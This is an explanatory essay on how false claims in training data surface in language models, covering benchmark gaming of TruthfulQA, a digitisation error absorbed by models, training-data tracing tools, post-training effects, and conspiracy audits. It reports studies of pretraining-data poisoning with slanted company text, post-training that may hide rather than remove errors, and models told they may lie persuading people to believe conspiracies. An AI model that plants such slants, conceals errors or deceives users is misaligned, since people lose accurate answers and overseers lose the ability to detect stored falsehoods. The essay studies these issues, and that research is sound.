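High scores on TruthfulQA also call for some caution, though test-taking tricks don't seem to explain most of the progress. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), a simple decision tree scored 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, because the true answers had recognisable patterns. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. Models did about as well on it as before, and the strongest one they tested probably came close to human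 accuracy.

Lin and colleagues warn that a strong score on TruthfulQA does not imply truthfulness in a specialised domain. The benchmark's questions cover general knowledge, and each comes with a source that supports the right answer. The questions and answers have also been online since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. None of this is true of the supplement's dose, so a model could match the human score on TruthfulQA and still answer 3 g.

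### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", found in scientific papers, shows how an obscure error can persist as models get larger. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) suggest that it arose from two unrelated mistakes. In the 1950s the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two papers in columns, and software that later digitised them read straight across the page, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. In 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the phrase in English, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

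A pseudonymous chemist noticed the phrase in a 2022 paper, according to Retraction Watch (2025). Springer Nature retracted that paper in 2024, citing compromised peer review among other problems. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the material came from bacteria. It later issued a correction. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

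Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had absorbed the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to complete, much like the test for memorised state-media phrases described earlier. GPT-2 and BERT, an early Google model, did not produce the phrase. GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The 17 most probable completions from one version of GPT-3.5 all used the phrase.

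The researchers compared what they knew about each model's training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* notes that they could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper. But the largest GPT-3 also has over 100 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so the difference between them doesn't prove that the new data was responsible.

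Completing a passage from the faulty scan is also weak evidence that a model has internalized the error. "Scanning electron microscopy" must be far more common in the corpus overall, but only the nonsense phrase appears in this passage, so a model can learn to complete the passage without ever recommending the technique. A better test would be to ask the model how to photograph bacterial spores and check whether it suggests the technique.

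The phrase is hard to remove. Common Crawl holds millions of gigabytes, and most commercial developers won't disclose what they took from it. A filter that deleted every page with the phrase would also delete the articles that explain the mistake. Researchers who use models to write papers can also reintroduce the phrase. The completion test works only for errors that somebody has already noticed, and nobody may ever notice a wrong dose for an obscure supplement.

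The fault was in the digitised text of genuine papers from an established journal, so filtering by publisher would not have helped.

### How to trace a claim to training text

Researchers can search for a claim directly if the developer has released the training data. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine for this purpose. The engine uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the engine can find them among a trillion tokens in about 40 comparisons. On average, it can count a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 20 milliseconds.

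*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extended this engine to search for whole answers. It compares an answer from an Olmo model with all of that model's training data. For OLMo 2 32B, that is 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data, and a search takes about four and a half seconds.

Suppose the model gives a 200-token answer about the supplement, which includes the wrong dose of 3 g. A trace would go as follows:

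1. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch may not run past a full stop or a line break.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, which is ten here. To rank them, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data and prefers the smallest product. Three tokens that each make up a millionth of the data give 10^-18, while six that each make up a hundredth give 10^-12, so the shorter stretch ranks higher. A stretch that contains the supplement's unusual name would probably survive this step.
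3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges any overlaps, and ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer.
4. The investigator reads the documents and records whether each one recommends 3 g, merely mentions it or warns against it. Most web documents come with their original address, so the investigator can also check who published them.
5. The investigator uses infini-gram to search for documents that contain the supplement's name together with either dose. If the search catches every wording, it finds the 34 documents that give 3 g and the six that give 0.3 g.

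The last step is essential because OLMoTrace searches only for wording from the answer, so it may miss documents that contradict a wrong answer. Even if the model had answered 0.3 g, the rule about full stops would probably split the dose at its decimal point.

### What a match proves

A match proves that the words were in the training data. Liu and colleagues caution that a match does not show that the document caused the answer or that the answer is true. In their example, the tool matches the model's statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair to pages with the same wording. It would match a popular falsehood in the same way.

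Matches can also come from different documents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes a trace of an answer about the singer Celine Dion, in which one sentence contains two separate matching stretches of text, one ending at the year 1988 and the next beginning with the Eurovision Song Contest. Unless the same document contains both, the matches don't show that the whole claim appeared anywhere in the model's training data.

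The absence of a match proves even less. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted a match, and in snippets of more than 15 tokens the tool did much worse than another method at ranking the true source first. The 34 supplement pages all word the dose differently, so a model could learn the 3 g figure from them and state it in words that match none of them.

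*TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing more strictly, as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. Some methods estimate this from gradients, but Liu and colleagues say they need too much compute to run on trillions of tokens. The most direct test is to delete the documents and train the model again, as Kandpal and colleagues did. For one supplement, a test that needs less compute would be to train a small model with and without the 34 pages, though a small model might not learn the dose in either case.

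### Whether post-training removes a claim

Post-training could change the model's stored knowledge, or it could leave that knowledge in place and teach the model not to state it. A claim that is still stored could reappear in the answer to an indirect question or after further training.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for stored facts before and after post-training. They gave a model a true statement and a similar false one, for example, two statements that each place a different city in France. They then copied the model's internal activity for the true statement into its processing of the false one, one position at a time. If the model's verdict moved from "false" towards "true", that position held relevant knowledge.

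For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of these positions were almost identical before and after post-training, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. Activity copied from the pretrained model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training had therefore added new representations while leaving the old ones usable. The internal pattern that separates true statements from false ones also changed little, but the pattern linked to refusing requests did change.

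These results suggest that a model learns to refuse mostly in post-training and keeps its earlier knowledge. But most of the statements were simple facts that post-training would not be expected to change. Du and colleagues also cite a closer parallel, in which training a model to avoid toxic language taught it to bypass the components that promote such language without removing them.

Political opinions provide evidence from a full set of training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples of documents from each stage of Olmo 3's training. For each of eight policy issues, they calculated

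stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

By the same formula, the supplement documents would score (34 − 6)/40 = 0.7 in favour of 3 g. The researchers also measured the model's own stance at each stage by asking it to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements and collecting 2,160 answers per statement.

The pretrained model already leaned the same way on the issues as the later versions. The correlation between its stances and those in its training data was 0.91 to 0.92, compared with 0.96 after the first stage of post-training and 0.93 after the second. The post-training data had a smaller share of political text than the pretraining data, but that text was more one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 6.3 to 1 in the first stage and 4.5 to 1 in the second, compared with less than 2 to 1 in pretraining.

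Each correlation is based on only eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues stress that it does not establish a cause. A bigger limitation here is that the pretraining and post-training data leaned the same way on every issue. The study therefore can't show which would have more influence if they disagreed, as they would if a developer tried to correct a fringe claim. Findings about opinions may also not apply to facts.

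*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports a more encouraging result. It tested models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, whose pretraining data included small amounts of text favouring one company over a rival (Boeing and Airbus, for example). Later training used ordinary examples of chat and safe behaviour, with nothing about the companies. After pretraining, the slant was about equally strong in models of different sizes, but the later training weakened it more in the larger ones.

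Post-training can therefore reduce a claim's effect without contradicting it. However, the test measured which company's name the model assigned a higher probability in a sentence, so it can't show whether the claim was gone or had become less likely to surface. Earlier evidence is less encouraging, because models that Kang and Choi trained further on correct answers still tended to give answers that often appeared with the subject.

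### Audits of conspiracy theories

Chatbots' answers about conspiracy theories reflect all this training, along with any search and safety rules. In November 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025, *Just Asking Questions*) posed as a casually curious user and asked seven chatbot versions about five long-debunked theories and four recent ones. The chatbots included ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok.

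The chatbots usually gave a factual rebuttal of the theories, whether the question was leading (78% of answers) or neutral (73%). Their rebuttals were most consistent on 9/11, Barack Obama's birthplace, chemtrails, and the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton. The rebuttals were weaker on two new claims, that Donald Trump had staged an assassination attempt and that he had rigged the 2024 election.

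This partly fits the idea that models handle well-refuted claims better, with two exceptions. Hurricane Milton was only a month old, yet chatbots rebutted the theory that someone had controlled it about as firmly as the one about 9/11. It may have helped that controlling a hurricane is so implausible, or that news outlets debunked the claim quickly. On the Kennedy assassination, which people have written about for 60 years, all the chatbots were largely non-committal, and some suggested that the CIA or the Mafia might have been involved. Evidently, a large amount of text about a theory doesn't ensure a firm rebuttal when much of that text supports the theory or treats the matter as open.

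FitzGerald and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to companies' safety rules, which they think focus on racism and on famous national traumas. Gemini gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, mostly about politics. These refusals aren't evidence of what the model learned. Some of the chatbots could also search the web, so the audit can't separate what they learned in training from what they retrieved.

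In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told newer models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief. Telling them to use only accurate information made them much less persuasive when arguing for a theory, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to do so. Neither arguing for a theory nor rebutting it shows whether a model treats it as true, because a model can argue well for a theory that it would reject if asked directly, and rebutting a theory requires information about it.

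### Claims that nobody has refuted

These audits all concern famous claims. Fact-checkers, journalists and encyclopedia editors have published corrections of most of them, and developers know to test for them. Claims about an obscure supplement, a fabricated paper in a narrow field, or a minor historical event known only from one fringe site have no published corrections, and developers don't know to test for them. The same was true of claims about bixonimania, the invented eye disease, until the hoax became widely known.

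A direct comparison would use two groups of false claims, one with many published corrections and one with none. The groups should match in how plausible the claims are and in how many training documents support them. Researchers would ask a pretrained model about every claim, with search turned off, and then ask the post-trained version the same questions. If b is the share of answers that assert the false claim before post-training and p is the share afterwards, the measurement is

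gap = (b − p for refuted claims) − (b − p for unrefuted claims)

If post-training teaches a general habit of truthfulness, it should reduce how often a model asserts refuted and unrefuted claims by about the same amount. If it works mainly by bringing out corrections the model has already read, it should reduce the refuted claims much more. For example, suppose the model asserts 40% of the claims in each group before post-training, and afterwards asserts 5% of the refuted ones and 35% of the unrefuted ones. The gap between the groups is then 30 percentage points, but a benchmark of famous misconceptions would cover only refuted claims and so show only the improvement from 40% to 5%.

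Olmo 3 would be a good model for this test because its training data and the versions from each stage are public. Researchers could use infini-gram to find the documents that mention each claim and sort them by whether they support or reject it. They would need to count refusals separately, since a model that answers "I don't know" may still retain the claim. Indirect questions would help detect this. If the model declines to give the supplement's dose but still gives a day's supply as ten 300-milligram capsules, post-training has only hidden the error.

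Well-matched claims would be hard to find because people mostly refute claims that have already spread widely. In a stronger test, researchers would invent several hundred false claims, add the same number of supporting documents for each to a pretraining corpus, and also add corrections for a randomly chosen half of the claims. Repeating this at several model sizes would also show whether larger models reject unrefuted claims more often or just learn them better.
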